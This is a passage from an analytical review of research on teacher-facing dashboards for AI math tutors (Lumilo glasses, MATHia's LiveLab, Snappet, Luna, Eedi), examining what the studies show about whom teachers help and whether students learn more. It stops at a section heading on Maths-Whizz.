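The team then piloted the glasses in schools and refined them using causal alignment analysis. In this procedure, designers start with an outcome, such as better test scores, and work backwards to the changes in students' behaviour that could produce it, what teachers would have to do to bring about those changes, and how a display could prompt teachers to do it. They then check each link against what happens in class. According to Holstein and Aleven, the glasses appeared to direct teachers' attention where the designers thought students needed it most only after four pilot studies with 14 teachers and 304 students.

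The experiment itself, which the team published in 2018, involved 343 students in 18 classes at four schools. Their eight teachers had all used AI tutors before and had taught middle-school mathematics for at least five years. Students took a 15-minute test on solving equations, worked with Lynnette for two class sessions, and took another 15-minute test. The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three conditions:

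- No glasses. The teacher walked around and looked over students' shoulders, as in any lesson with the software.
- Plain glasses. The teacher wore a stripped-down version with no symbols and no analysis, but could still pick a student and see that student's screen from a distance.
- Full Lumilo. The teacher could see screens from a distance and also had the symbols and the deep-dive screens.

The researchers balanced the assignment of conditions within each teacher's classes, which reduces the risk that one condition got the better teachers. But with only eighteen classes, the eight teachers could not all have tried all three conditions. The researchers left out 57 students (about one in six) who had missed at least one day, and analysed the remaining 286.

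Students learned more when their teacher used full Lumilo than in either of the other conditions. The comparison with ordinary lessons is demanding because those students already had an effective tutor and a teacher free to help them. Holstein and Aleven show the gains in a chart but don't state an effect size, so their account alone isn't enough to compare the gains with the 0.2 standard deviations from the Cognitive Tutor trial.

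With full Lumilo, students with low starting scores improved more than similar students in the other conditions, while students with high starting scores did about as well as they would have otherwise. This weakened a pattern seen in classes without the symbols, whether or not the teacher wore glasses, where students who already knew more tended to gain more from the software. Teachers who had the symbols also spent much more of their time on students with low starting scores.

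Teachers' time and students' learning both shifted towards the same students, so it is plausible that the teachers' help caused the improvement. The help must have come in quite small doses. In the pilots, an average visit lasted about 24 seconds, although teachers often came back to the same student several times. Often the teacher just asked "So what should you do next?" or told the student that she could finish on her own, without explaining any mathematics. That may be enough for a student who is stuck in an unproductive pattern with the software.

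This result has limits. The students had only two sessions with the software, in classes of about 19, with experienced teachers and researchers present. Spending less time with stronger students that week did them no measurable harm, but doing so for a year might. The experiment also can't show whether teachers would keep using the signals, which the later research on MATHia and ordinary school dashboards examines.

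### How much came from being watched

The researchers included the plain glasses because students might work harder for a teacher in a strange headset, whatever it displayed. Many apparently did, since more than half of the gain from full Lumilo also appeared with the plain glasses, according to The Hechinger Report.

Teachers with the plain glasses could still look at a student's screen from across the room, so better-informed help might explain some of the gain. But these teachers did not shift their time towards weaker students. Tes, a British education magazine, also reports that students were less likely to game the software even when the teacher had only these glasses. It quotes the researchers as suggesting that the benefit "may be due to a motivational effect" of students knowing that a teacher was monitoring them.

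Only the full version produced the remaining gain, which Holstein and Aleven attribute to the analytics. This is a reasonable reading, but some of that gain could also have come from students feeling watched. With plain glasses, students knew that the teacher might be watching. With full Lumilo, a student who rapidly clicked through hints might find the teacher beside her a minute later and learn that the teacher could detect what she was doing. The experiment had no condition to rule out this effect. The narrowing of the gap is harder to explain this way because it appeared only where teachers had the symbols and went to the weaker students, so it is stronger evidence for the analytics than the difference in average scores.

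Holstein told The Hechinger Report that he expected the gain from the headset alone to fade as the novelty wore off. He also advised schools not to treat the result as a reason to monitor students more closely, saying he would not want to encourage "the feeling of being policed by the teacher". But students in the pilots reacted very positively overall. One was nervous before the lesson and said the researcher was going to let the teacher "spy on us". The teacher came over several times that day with help the student had not asked for, and by the end the student thought it was "awesome" that the teacher "just knew when I needed help". Students elsewhere may react less positively, especially if a teacher uses the alerts mainly to catch them doing something wrong.

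### The student who could not see red and green

During one pilot lesson, the glasses displayed a misuse alert, "Abusing hints?", over a student's head. The teacher thought this was out of character and went over to ask how the student was doing. The student was colour-blind and could not distinguish the green that Lynnette uses to mark correct steps from the red it uses for incorrect ones. This had led to frustration and heavy use of the hints.

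The software correctly detected a pattern of hint use that usually means a student is avoiding work, but it had no information about why this student was using hints that way. The word "abusing" in the alert implied a motive, and the implication was wrong. Teachers had been uneasy about the same kind of judgement when they saw the label for careless errors.

If the software had acted on its own conclusion, for example by making the student wait longer for each hint, it would have restricted the help the student could still use and made the student more frustrated. If Lynnette also counted hint requests as wrong answers, as knowledge tracing usually does, it would have underestimated the student's skills, and a mastery rule would have assigned extra practice to someone whose real problem was the colour of the feedback. The case illustrates why Baker wanted software to report such patterns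 to a person.

Much of this depended on the teacher, who knew the student well enough to doubt the alert and had time to walk over. A substitute teacher might have told the student to stop clicking. So might a regular teacher if the student had a reputation for gaming the software, because the alert would have matched what the teacher already believed. Holstein and colleagues report this as an observation from a year of pilots and don't count how often teachers questioned or accepted wrong alerts.

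In another class, an alert correctly indicated that a normally diligent student had been idle for over five minutes. The student was playing online video games. When the teacher asked how the student was feeling, the student mentioned a break-up that weekend, and the teacher offered the student the day off from mathematics. Both teachers treated the alert as a reason to talk to the student, not as a judgment of what the student had done wrong.

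### Which kind of attention went with learning

The glasses also record what the teacher does, so researchers could look more closely at which kinds of attention were associated with better results. Karumbaiah and colleagues analysed data on 173 students in ten classes, taught by six teachers who had used Lumilo. They counted how often the teacher looked at each student, opened the student's deep-dive screen, and came within four feet of the student. They expected these visits to matter most, since students are most likely to notice them.

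After adjusting for starting scores and behaviour in the software, students whose screens the teacher opened more often for deep dives gained more (coefficient 0.19, confidence interval 0.07 to 0.31). Deep dives accounted for a modest 3.1% of the variation in learning gains, and looks and visits explained nothing significant beyond that.

One explanation is that teachers used the deep-dive screen to find out what was wrong and then helped without walking over. A teacher named Mawhinney told The Hechinger Report about doing this, calling out advice about a missing negative sign from across the room. Visits are also a poor measure of help, because a teacher within four feet of a student may be offering praise, glancing at the student's screen or saying nothing.

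The association doesn't show that opening the screen caused the learning, because nobody assigned deep dives at random. Teachers didn't reserve them for struggling students either, and in interviews some said they opened the screens of several high-achieving students in a row to judge how the whole class was doing. The researchers also used an automatic procedure to choose the model's variables, which tends to make the ones it keeps look more certain than they are. The finding fits the teachers' original request to see the work behind each inference, but it would take an experiment with and without the deep-dive screen to establish that the screen itself helps.

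### Seeing more without being able to change more

The pilots also revealed needs that the glasses did not meet. Teachers had suggested a button for students to ask for help without the class noticing, and in live classes students wanted more private ways to reach the teacher. One student typed secret messages into the box meant for equations, knowing that the teacher could read them through the glasses. Teachers also wanted to identify groups of students with the same difficulty so that they could explain it once. Lumilo summarised the whole class and each student but offered no quick way to find these groups.

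Teachers also complained about their lack of control, and the glasses seem to have made these complaints worse. After seeing more of how the tutor treated their students, some teachers noticed more of its limitations and were frustrated that they could do little about them. One wanted to explain to a student why she had to do twenty problems on a level when a classmate had to do only two. Lumilo gave some insight into such decisions, but not enough for the teacher to answer.

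A teacher also wanted to report wrong alerts and adjust the rules behind them, and suggested that students should be able to see and contest the software's assessments of them, with the teacher deciding each case. The colour-blind student would have had good grounds to contest one. Such a system would also give the teacher more decisions to make during a lesson, which would be hard on somebody who already finds the number of alerts stressful.

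Another teacher kept seeing students get stuck in the same place, where the built-in hints were not helping. The teacher gave student after student the same explanation, and wished the software could listen and pass it on the next time somebody got stuck. The glasses had made a fault in the tutor visible, but the teacher still had to compensate for it by hand. Holstein later told the Institute of Education Sciences, which helped fund the work, that he had explored only "a small subset" of the opportunities teachers saw for changing tutoring software.

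### Lumilo 2

Holstein had planned a large national study for April 2020, but the researchers postponed it when the pandemic closed schools. Meanwhile, an intermediate project, also funded by IES, set out to build versions for tablets and phones as well as headsets.

A full successor is now under way. IES's *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024) describes a $1,993,956 grant to Carnegie Mellon, running from July 2024 to June 2027. Vincent Aleven leads the project, with Steven Ritter as co-principal investigator. They plan to work with about 60 classes in grades 6 to 8, some using Lynnette and others MATHia, Carnegie Learning's commercial program. IES lists the grant as open, with no publications so far.

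The project includes two experiments. In the first, some teachers will get live information about their students, while others will get a limited version that shows only how students were doing up to that day. Because both groups will use the tool, this design should help control for the effect of students feeling watched. It will also test whether teachers need live signals or could do as well with a good summary before class.

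In the second experiment, all the teachers will have the live display, and some will also get recommendations about whom to help and how. This is close to the nudge that teachers rejected in the storyboards and then partly asked for after trying the prototype. If the recommendations improve learning, schools will have to decide how much weight teachers should give them. Neither experiment includes a group without the tool, so even a clear result would not show how much the tool helps students compared with an ordinary lesson using the software. The plan also lacks a way for teachers to change what the software does once they have seen that it is wrong, which they had asked for from the start.

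## MATHia: whom teachers help, session after session

In the Lumilo experiment, students learned more when their teacher could see who was stuck, but each class used the software for only two sessions. Over a school year, a teacher chooses whom to help in dozens of lessons, and those choices can become habits. In *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects*, Jin, Jackson and colleagues (2026) looked for such habits among teachers using MATHia, the successor to Cognitive Tutor. They interviewed nine teachers, then analysed a year of logs from 14 classes whose teachers had recorded some of the help they gave.

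The teachers said they prioritized idle students and tried to share their attention fairly. The logs are broadly consistent with what they said about idle students, but students who had received help before were more likely to receive it again, a pattern Jin and colleagues call "sticky" help. The effect is probably real, but it is small, and the records it is based on almost certainly omit most of the help teachers gave.

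### LiveLab

More than 600,000 students a year use MATHia, usually in two mathematics lessons a week. Since 2018 their teachers have also had LiveLab, a dashboard that lists the class and updates during the lesson. Fancsali, Sandbothe and Ritter (2023), in *Orchestrating Classrooms and Tutoring with Carnegie Learning's MATHia and LiveLab*, describe the four labels a student can have:

- Offline: not logged in.
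- Idle: logged in, but inactive for at least five minutes.
- Monitor: three or fewer of the last ten actions were correct.
- Working: active and not in the Monitor group.

A life-preserver icon appears beside a student who will probably run out of problems before mastering the topic. To predict this, the software compares its knowledge tracing estimate for each skill with a threshold that depends on how often the student has practised the skill. A student who runs out of problems, typically after 25, moves on without mastering the topic, as in Cognitive Tutor. LiveLab then notifies the teacher, but as of 2023 the teacher saw the notice only if LiveLab was open at the time.

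Clicking a name brings up the student's current topic and the estimate for each skill. Teachers also wanted to replay a student's steps within a problem, and Fancsali and colleagues list this feature among the most requested. Teachers who helped design Lumilo made much the same request.

LiveLab also has a "Mark as Helped" button that teachers can press after helping a student. The log then records the student and the time. Jin and colleagues know who got help in the 14 classes only from these records.

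### What the teachers said

The nine teachers taught grades 6 to 9, in classes of 10 to 36 students, and six had used MATHia. Each interview lasted an hour. The researchers first played a video of Lumilo so that everyone had the same vocabulary for signals such as "idle" and "struggle". They then asked whom the teacher had helped first in a recent lesson, and why.

Of the signals in the video, teachers most often gave top priority to idleness and misuse. One would go to idle students first, then to those learning inefficiently, and then to those struggling with the mathematics. Another also put idle students ahead of struggling ones. This order makes some sense if a few words will get an idle student working again. One teacher took a large number of idle students as a sign that the lesson was at fault and replanned it on the spot.

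Teachers also talked a lot about fairness. One teacher, who had 32 students in a class, wanted education to be "extremely, extremely fair". Another changed the seating every two weeks and regrouped students using data from the dashboard. A third said students who had already been helped twice in a lesson should probably get individual attention later, so they did not take up too much of the class's time. Most teachers preferred to let classmates help each other first, which the software does not record.

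But the same teachers also described students who needed extra time, frequent redirection or support in Spanish, so fairness did not simply mean giving every student equal help. A teacher could return to the same student every lesson and still be doing what these teachers said they wanted to do.

### What the button recorded

The logs cover 339 students in ten American schools during 2022–23 and contain 1,437,055 actions. They don't show when lessons began and ended, so the researchers inferred the times from student activity. They counted a lesson only if at least five students were active, and treated it as over when nobody in the class did anything for 7.5 minutes. This gave 9,565 student sessions, where a session is one student's work in one lesson. The average lesson had about 15 active students and lasted 38 minutes.

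Teachers marked help in 364 of those sessions, or 3.8%. The rate was 2.6% for students with no earlier mark and 6.8% for students with one.

Some of that gap must come from differences between teachers. A teacher who presses the button often will have more students with a history of help and also more new marks. Jin and colleagues therefore used a regression with a separate baseline for each student and each class, adjusted for idle time, late starts and class size. Earlier help still multiplied the odds of help by 1.32 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.46). The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 2.7, so the adjustments removed most of the gap. For a student who would otherwise have a 2.6% chance of a mark, the adjusted ratio means a chance of about 3.4%.

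Even the 1.32 may be too high. With about one mark per student in the whole year, it is hard to estimate which students teachers tend to help anyway, so the regression probably counts some of that tendency as an effect of earlier help.

NC State's press release, *Teachers Tend to Help the Same Kids Repeatedly When Using AI-Powered Tutoring* (2026), makes the pattern sound much stronger than it is. Students with a history of help had no help marked in 93% of their later sessions. The study also had no comparison classes without tutoring software, so it can't show that the software affects whom teachers help.

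Jin and colleagues also write that half the students receive all the help in the average session. That cannot describe single lessons, because 364 marks over roughly 600 lessons is fewer than one per lesson, but it does fit the year as a whole. The 2.6% figure implies about 180 first-time marks, so about 180 students, just over half, received at least one during the year. If teachers had given out the 364 marks at random, about a third of the students would still have received none, so recorded help was somewhat more concentrated than chance would make it.

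Help can become far more concentrated on a few students when students have to ask for it. Fancsali and colleagues describe an online chat service for 16,905 university-level users of Cognitive Tutor. Just 2.1% of these users took up 55.4% of the time with human tutors, and over 80% never used the service. In MATHia classes, too, teachers may keep helping the same students partly because those students often raise their hands.

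The biggest weakness is that the button misses some of the help teachers give. By its count, teachers using MATHia helped fewer than one student per lesson, which is hard to believe given how short and frequent visits were in the Lumilo pilots. The researchers also chose these classes because their teachers used the button relatively often, so marks are presumably rarer elsewhere. If teachers mainly press it for students they are already watching, the same students will keep getting marked even if teachers spread their help more widely.

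### Idle students and struggling students

When a student was idle, the odds of a mark in the same session were 2.74 times as high, which agrees with what teachers said about their priorities. Some of the idleness may be a result of the help, though. Jin and colleagues count a student as idle after two minutes without any action in the software, so a student who stops working to talk to the teacher for two minutes counts as idle.

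Position sensors give a better idea of the order of events. In *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of Teacher Practices in Supporting Student Learning and Engagement*, Karumbaiah, Borchers and colleagues (2023) tracked one veteran teacher through five classes for three days. The students used Lynnette instead of MATHia. Students were idle just before 23% of the teacher's visits, compared with 14% of the time overall. So this teacher was more likely to visit students who were idle, though most visits went to students who were not. Only 14% of visits went to the student who had been struggling or disengaged the longest. However, with the settings the researchers chose, the sensors detected just 17% of the visits that people had coded by hand.

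It is harder to tell whether struggle predicts help. *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* defines an indicator for struggle but reports no result for it. *Who to Help?* (Jin, Borchers and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same data plus one more class, divided lessons into 15-minute slices. Idleness again predicted help, with an odds ratio of 3.26. Struggle did not, but its odds ratio of 0.78 had a confidence interval of 0.22 to 2.75, so teachers may have helped struggling students less than others, more than others or about the same.

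Struggling students were more likely to ask the software for hints, with an odds ratio of 2.46. The 2025 paper therefore describes a mismatch in which struggling students turn to the software while teachers attend to students who have visibly stopped working. This is plausible and fits the order of priorities in the interviews, but the interval is wide, so it remains a hypothesis. Teachers could also see the "Idle" label in LiveLab, so the researchers cannot tell whether teachers were using their own judgement or responding to the label. The label matches the researchers' own indicator only loosely, because LiveLab waits five minutes before showing it and the indicator needs only two.

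### From one session to the next

To find out whether help in one lesson affects the next, Jin and colleagues used a cross-lagged panel model. It follows two things over time, here whether a student received help and whether the student was idle, and predicts each of them from both in the previous session. That gives four relationships:

| Previous session | Next session | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
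| Help | Help | 0.37 |
| Idle | Idle | 0.12 |
| Idle | Help | −0.10 |
| Help | Idle | −0.05 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The first two rows measure persistence. The last two are the cross-lagged paths, which researchers compare to judge whether idleness leads to help or the reverse. A student who was idle in one session was slightly less likely to get help in the next, after allowing for whether the student had just received help. Jin and colleagues suggest that teachers treat idleness as a passing state that needs a quick response, and check again on students they have helped.

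They also conclude that idleness is more likely to influence later help than the reverse, but their test does not support this ranking because the difference between −0.10 and −0.05 was not statistically significant (p = 0.365).

The method also has a well-known problem. Suppose one student needs help in a fifth of her lessons all year and another almost never does, and nothing that happens on Monday affects Tuesday. A student who got help on Monday is more likely to be the first of the two, and therefore more likely to get help on Tuesday. The model would treat this as an effect of Monday's help. Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that stable differences between people can lead researchers to find effects that don't exist, or to get an effect's direction or sign wrong. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*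 reports simulations in which, under realistic assumptions, the model was very likely to find false effects.

A newer version avoids much of this by giving each person their own baseline. Jin and colleagues cite the critique by Hamaker and colleagues but use the older version. Their separate regression does include individual baselines, so its odds ratio of 1.32 is better evidence that teachers keep helping the same students than the 0.37 in the table. No such regression supports the finding that teachers neglect previously idle students. That finding could come from a few students who were often idle and seldom received marks, perhaps because a classroom aide sat with them.

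Jin and colleagues acknowledge that teachers may also keep returning to certain students because those students need more help. Low proficiency does not explain the pattern well. In the 2025 analysis, a student's estimated starting proficiency had almost no relation to how likely the teacher was to help (r = −0.07), and Karumbaiah and colleagues found no relation between test scores before the lessons and the teacher's visits. But a student can also need attention because of language, confidence or a tendency to chat, and none of the studies measured those needs. Without such a measure, nobody can say whether it was unfair for teachers to keep helping the same students.

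### Did the help last?

Jin and colleagues next asked whether help in one session led to more learning in the following one. To estimate learning they used the additive factors model, which predicts whether a student's first attempt at a step will be right:

log-odds of a correct answer = θ + β + γ × n

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of P ÷ (1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. θ is the student's general level, β is how easy the skill is, and n is how many times the student has practised it. γ is the gain from each practice, which this version of the model assumes is the same for every student and skill. The researchers fitted the model to 425,285 first attempts on 827 skills and counted a skill as newly acquired when a student's predicted chance of a correct answer first passed 80%.

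Students tended to acquire more new skills in sessions where they received help, although the correlation was weak (about 0.13). Help did not predict the number of new skills in the next session. Students who had just acquired new skills were a little less likely to get help next time, which could mean that teachers moved on from students who were making progress.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the measurable benefits of teachers' help are largely confined to the session in which it occurs. They add that this doesn't make help ineffective. The next session may cover different skills, teachers may be helping students who would otherwise have done worse, and some help may consist of little more than giving the answer.

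A more basic problem is that this measure could hardly detect a lasting benefit. The estimate of γ was 0.0092, so each practice raises the odds of a correct answer by about 0.9%. At that rate, a student needs about 31 more practices to go from a 75% chance of success (log-odds of 1.10) to 80% (1.39). Nothing else in the formula changes between sessions. If a teacher's explanation on Monday let a student solve every equation on Tuesday, knowledge tracing would raise its estimate after each correct answer, but this model would only add to the practice count. The student's better answers would raise θ slightly, but θ is a single number for the whole year, so it would rise just as much for the lessons before the explanation. The count of new skills therefore mostly reflects how much students practised and which skills they worked on.

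The slope is also suspiciously shallow. *Brief but Impactful* (Borchers, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), another study of MATHia, reports that students usually need about seven practices to master a skill. At γ = 0.0092, seven practices would take a student from 75% to only 76%. The mastery rule may be partly responsible, because students who learn a skill quickly stop practising it, so the later records come from those still having trouble. *The "Astonishing Regularity" Revisited* (Lee, Lichand and colleagues, 2026) examines how the length of practice sequences affects learning-rate estimates from a closely related model.

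Practice may also explain why help and new skills were correlated within a session. Borchers and colleagues studied remote tutors who visited students by video call while they worked in MATHia, and found that students completed steps 61% faster during a visit. This probably overstates the effect of visits, because the researchers excluded the roughly one in four conversations during which the student did nothing in the software for a minute. Students who work faster also don't always learn more. In some of the visits that sped up work the most, the tutor broke a problem into moves such as "subtract 84 on both sides", which a student can follow without understanding.

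Students' answers give more direct evidence. In the classes Karumbaiah and colleagues tracked, students who started with more knowledge kept improving after the teacher visited them, while those who started with less gave more correct answers, but only for about two minutes. The data come from one teacher, whose visits were poorly detected, but they support the idea that a brief visit often gets a weaker student past one step without preparing her for the next.

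### Showing teachers whom they have not visited

Jin and colleagues propose that dashboards track the teacher's attention as well as the students' work. A panel could list students who have had few visits, and a prompt at the start of the lesson could suggest a quick round of the whole class. They also mention "soft caps or cooldowns" on repeated visits to the same student. According to Carnegie Learning's *Using LiveLab to Support Students*, LiveLab can already list at-risk students first and group students by topic, but the guide describes no way to see which students the teacher has missed.

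One teacher's reaction suggests that teachers might use such a list. When Karumbaiah and colleagues showed the teacher in their study a picture of where the visits had gone, the teacher pointed to a student at the back and said, "I barely stopped by him, and he's the kid who is struggling". The teacher planned to check on him more often and considered changing the seating. The researchers did not check whether either happened.

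It is less clear that spreading visits more widely would help students learn. In the remote tutoring study, students worked 41% faster than usual during a ten-minute visit and 48% faster during a twenty-minute one, so Borchers and colleagues recommend several short visits over a few long ones, with at least one early in the lesson. But Karumbaiah and colleagues found that, for the same total time with the teacher, students who had more and shorter visits learned less. Neither study assigned visits at random, and struggling students may get more of them. Karumbaiah's study measured test scores, which are closer to what teachers care about than the speed measured in the tutoring study, but it involved only one teacher.

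The proposals also differ in how much they leave to the teacher. A list of unvisited students adds information, and a teacher can ignore it when one student plainly needs more time. A cap discourages another visit to that student, whatever the reason. Teachers in the Lumilo design sessions rejected a similar nudge to leave one student for another. *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* concludes in favour of showing teachers the pattern and letting them judge it by their own idea of fairness, which is the better version of the proposal.

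Either feature would need a much fuller record of visits. Teachers now mark fewer than one visit per lesson, so a panel based on the current button would list nearly the whole class as unvisited every day. Position sensors would spare teachers the button, but the ones tested so far miss most visits. They would also create a minute-by-minute record of the teacher's movements, which a school might use for other purposes. If dashboards keep relying on the button, teachers will have to press it after almost every conversation, even in the busiest lessons. Otherwise, teachers will not be able to tell from the list whether they overlooked a student or helped one and forgot to mark the visit.

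## Dashboards in ordinary schools: whether teachers look and what follows

In the MATHia classes, researchers could not tell whether teachers went to idle students because of a dashboard label or because they could see the students weren't working. Studies in Dutch primary schools come closer to answering this, because observers sat in ordinary lessons and noted when the teacher looked at the dashboard and what they did next.

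A dashboard can help a student learn only if the teacher looks at it, works out what the data mean and acts on them effectively. Van Kessel, Molenaar and colleagues (2025), in *Primary School Teacher Perspectives on Effective Dashboard Use in the Classroom*, use a similar model of awareness, interpretation and enactment. A teacher who never looks at the dashboard supervises the software in name only, because it goes on choosing problems whether or not anybody is watching.

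### Eight looks in fifty minutes

About 40% of Dutch primary schools use adaptive software, according to van Kessel and colleagues. The main studies concern Snappet, which runs on tablets. After the teacher explains a topic, the whole class works through the same 25 or so problems. The software then picks further problems for each student, aiming for a 75% chance of a right answer. The teacher's screen shows a row of blocks for each student, with green for right on the first try, orange for right on a later try, and red for wrong. Other screens show each student's progress and rank students against all other students using Snappet. The teacher has to click further to see the actual mistakes.

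In a 2017 study, observers followed 38 teachers at eight schools through one 50-minute mathematics lesson each. The teachers looked at the dashboard 317 times, an average of 8.3 times per lesson, mostly while students were practising on their own. One teacher looked 22 times and another twice. The teachers probably looked more often than usual, since each knew that an observer was recording every look.

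Nobody has explained the variation in dashboard use well. According to van Kessel and colleagues, Van Leeuwen, Knoop-Van Campen and colleagues found in *How teacher characteristics relate to how teachers use dashboards* that teachers' age, gender, motivation and teaching experience were not directly related to use.

In *How Teachers integrate Dashboards into their Feedback Practices*, Knoop-van Campen and Molenaar (2020) recorded the feedback that 45 teachers gave in 65 lessons and what prompted it. Teachers gave 56% of it on their own initiative, 26% in answer to a student's question, and 18% after looking at the dashboard. The dashboard prompted no feedback in 13 of the lessons. Knoop-van Campen and Molenaar conclude that the teachers in those lessons had not made it part of their practice. However, some of them may have looked at it and seen nothing that needed a response.

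### What teachers made of the colours

After each lesson in the 2017 study, a researcher reviewed with the teacher each time they had looked at the dashboard, and asked what knowledge they had used to interpret it. Teachers most often said they had used their knowledge of the particular student. A slow pace means something different for a student who is usually careful and accurate than for one who usually finishes early. Teachers also often analysed the kinds of mistakes students were making.

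Teachers took no action after about a quarter of their looks at the dashboard. In the interviews, they often explained that they had confirmed the class was on track or had seen errors that did not need attention yet. Deciding not to intervene is a proper part of supervision, so counting only actions understates how much teachers use a dashboard. But nobody checked whether the teachers had read the data correctly, and people asked to explain a decision afterwards can usually find a reason for it.

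Teachers who rarely looked at the dashboard relied mostly on what they already knew about their students. Those who looked more often also used the errors and progress it showed, and responded in more varied ways. Some of this difference arises simply because a teacher who looks twenty times has more chances to show variety than one who looks three times.

Van Kessel and colleagues interviewed 26 teachers who used dashboards daily. The teachers stressed that using dashboards requires knowledge of teaching and the ability to turn data into decisions. Earlier research that the paper reviews found that teachers can often read the displays, but most have trouble interpreting them and deciding what to do. The interviews can't show how common these difficulties are, because the researchers recruited daily users through a professional network, which left out teachers who had given up on their dashboards.

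### What teachers did next, and for whom

Of the 317 times teachers looked at the dashboard in the 2017 study, 118 led to feedback and 90 to extra instruction. Only 27 led the teacher to change a student's materials or pace. Teachers mostly used the dashboard to add their own help to what the software was doing.

Knoop-van Campen, Wise and Molenaar (2021), in *The equalizing effect of teacher dashboards on feedback in K-12 classrooms*, asked whether the feedback teachers gave after looking at a dashboard differed from their other feedback. They distinguished task feedback, such as pointing out that a student forgot to carry a number; process feedback on how the student is going about the work, such as telling him to read the explanation before he starts; and personal feedback, a general remark like "You are doing great!" Feedback researchers generally consider process feedback more useful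 than task feedback, and personal feedback the least useful.

In 35 lessons, nearly half the feedback after a look was process feedback, compared with 12% of the rest. The larger set of observations does not show this difference:

| What prompted the feedback | Task | Process | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 lessons: teacher or student | 85% | 12% | 2% |
| 35 lessons: dashboard | 44% | 48% | 8% |
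| 65 lessons: teacher or student | 30% | 31% | 28% |
| 65 lessons: dashboard | 36% | 28% | 28% |

Knoop-van Campen and Molenaar nevertheless write that dashboards stimulated process feedback in the 65 lessons. Their counts support this only weakly, if at all. Teachers gave process feedback more often after a student's question (41%) than after looking at the dashboard, and about as often on their own initiative (26%). Observers also did not record the type of a quarter of the dashboard-prompted feedback, which could change the comparison in either direction.

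The two sets of observations also differ in how much feedback teachers gave. Teachers in the 35 lessons gave fewer than five pieces of feedback per lesson without the dashboard, while those in the 65 lessons gave about 42. The smaller study counted only feedback to specific students, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the gap makes it hard to trust that the 12% reflects how teachers normally talk to a class.

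The "equalising effect" in the paper's title concerns students of different abilities. When teachers gave task or process feedback without first looking at the dashboard, 6% of it was process feedback for students in the bottom quarter on a national test, compared with 25% for those in the top quarter. These percentages are based on only 4 pieces of process feedback to low scorers and 9 to high scorers. After looking at the dashboard, teachers gave all groups a similar mix. High scorers still tended to get a larger share of process feedback, but this tendency was about half as strong and not distinguishable from zero. The researchers did not test whether the two patterns differed.

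It's also unclear whether an equal mix is better. Knoop-van Campen, Wise and Molenaar cite research suggesting that weaker students may benefit more from specific corrections, but also the argument that giving these students only corrections denies them a challenge.

The dashboard did not clearly change which students got feedback. The 2017 study found a shift from weaker students towards average and strong ones that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), while the 2021 paper found no significant difference. Such a shift would be the opposite of what happened with the Lumilo glasses. Lumilo marked students who were stuck, whereas Snappet shows everyone's answers, and teachers who already visit the weaker students may use it to check on the others.

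In most of these lessons, teachers looked at the dashboard, interpreted what it showed and acted on it. None of the three studies measured what students learned as a result.

### Luna: from the report to the next lesson

Luna is a prototype dashboard for planning lessons, built for Lynnette, the equation tutor used with Lumilo. It shows which skills students have mastered, what errors they make, and how their progress compares with the time they have spent. Its developers tested whether using it affected student learning, in a study with five teachers and 17 classes.

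Students worked with Lynnette for an hour and took a test. Their teacher then planned a 40-minute lesson while thinking aloud, using Luna for eight of the classes and only memory and experience for the other nine. Students did not use the software during that lesson, so any difference in their gains on a second test should reflect the teaching. The researchers counted each point a teacher took from Luna and followed it through the plan and into the classroom:

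| Stage | Points per class | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher took it from Luna | 12.6 | 100% |
| It went into the lesson plan | 5.6 | 45% |
| It came up in the lesson | 3.4 | 27% |

Some of the 12.6 points only confirmed what the teacher already thought, but others changed the lesson. One teacher dropped a topic that the class had mastered, and another grouped students by their progress. When planning, teachers used 71% of the points about students doing badly and 20% of those about students doing well.

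The changed plans did not lead to measurably more learning (p = 0.11 for the difference in gains). Some information was lost at every stage, but some reached the students, so either it did not help them learn more or the study was too small to detect the benefit. The second explanation is quite likely. Teachers had only 20 minutes to plan two or three lessons with an unfamiliar tool, and students took the second test within a day, without any practice in between. The same five teachers taught both sets of classes. A difference of three or four points from a single lesson would be hard to detect in 17 classes, especially as the Luna classes had started with lower scores.

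A later study of another dashboard, *Following the Impact Chain of the LA Cockpit* (Karademir, Borgards and colleagues, 2024), did find a benefit. It compared secondary-school classes whose teachers had a dashboard with classes whose teachers did not, 22 classes and 403 students in all. Students in the dashboard classes gained significantly more knowledge. Their teachers could send feedback from the dashboard itself, and sent 355 messages, mostly about process. This may have helped because teachers could act on the data without remembering them until the next lesson. But the researchers did not assign classes at random, so differences between the teachers or classes could also explain the result.

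### Homework that teachers set and forgot

Maier notes in *How To Use Teacher Dashboards To Support Learning* that teachers sometimes largely ignore what dashboards show them. Eedi, a company whose mathematics platform British schools use for homework, believes this is why one of its trials failed.

Eedi's *AI in Education #7* describes an independently evaluated randomised trial with 3,448 Year 7 students (aged 11 and 12) in 20 schools. The comparison schools could use any other mathematics software. There was no clear difference after six months. The effect was 0.17 SD after a year, 0.46 SD after eighteen months and about 0.3 SD after two years. A second trial found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

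Eedi attributes the difference to what teachers did with the results. In the first trial, teachers used the data in their lessons, for example by opening the next day's class with the homework question that most students had got wrong. In the second, only 33% of teachers used Eedi in the classroom, and most only set the homework.

This is plausible, and the slow start in the first trial would fit teachers needing time to build new habits, but it is an explanation after the fact. Eedi gives no matching percentage for the first trial, and the schools in the two trials may have differed in other ways. Chance can also produce a significant result in one trial and a non-significant one in another. The explanation also suits the company, since it attributes the problem to how schools used the product. A much better test would be a trial that randomly assigned some teachers to start each lesson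 from the homework data.

If Eedi is right, the results didn't lead teachers to act in class. Teachers may never have opened them, or may have read them and changed nothing. These problems need different remedies, because training in how to read data won't help a teacher who has no time to open the report, and a reminder to open it won't help one who doesn't know how to respond to the results.

Either way, oversight lapsed even though teachers kept the power to see the results and change the homework. Baker's case for keeping tutoring software simple depends on a person acting on what the software reports, and in most of these classrooms apparently no one did. The homework routine would not have revealed this, because students kept answering questions and the software kept marking their answers.

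### Maths-Whizz: a gain without a record of who read the reports

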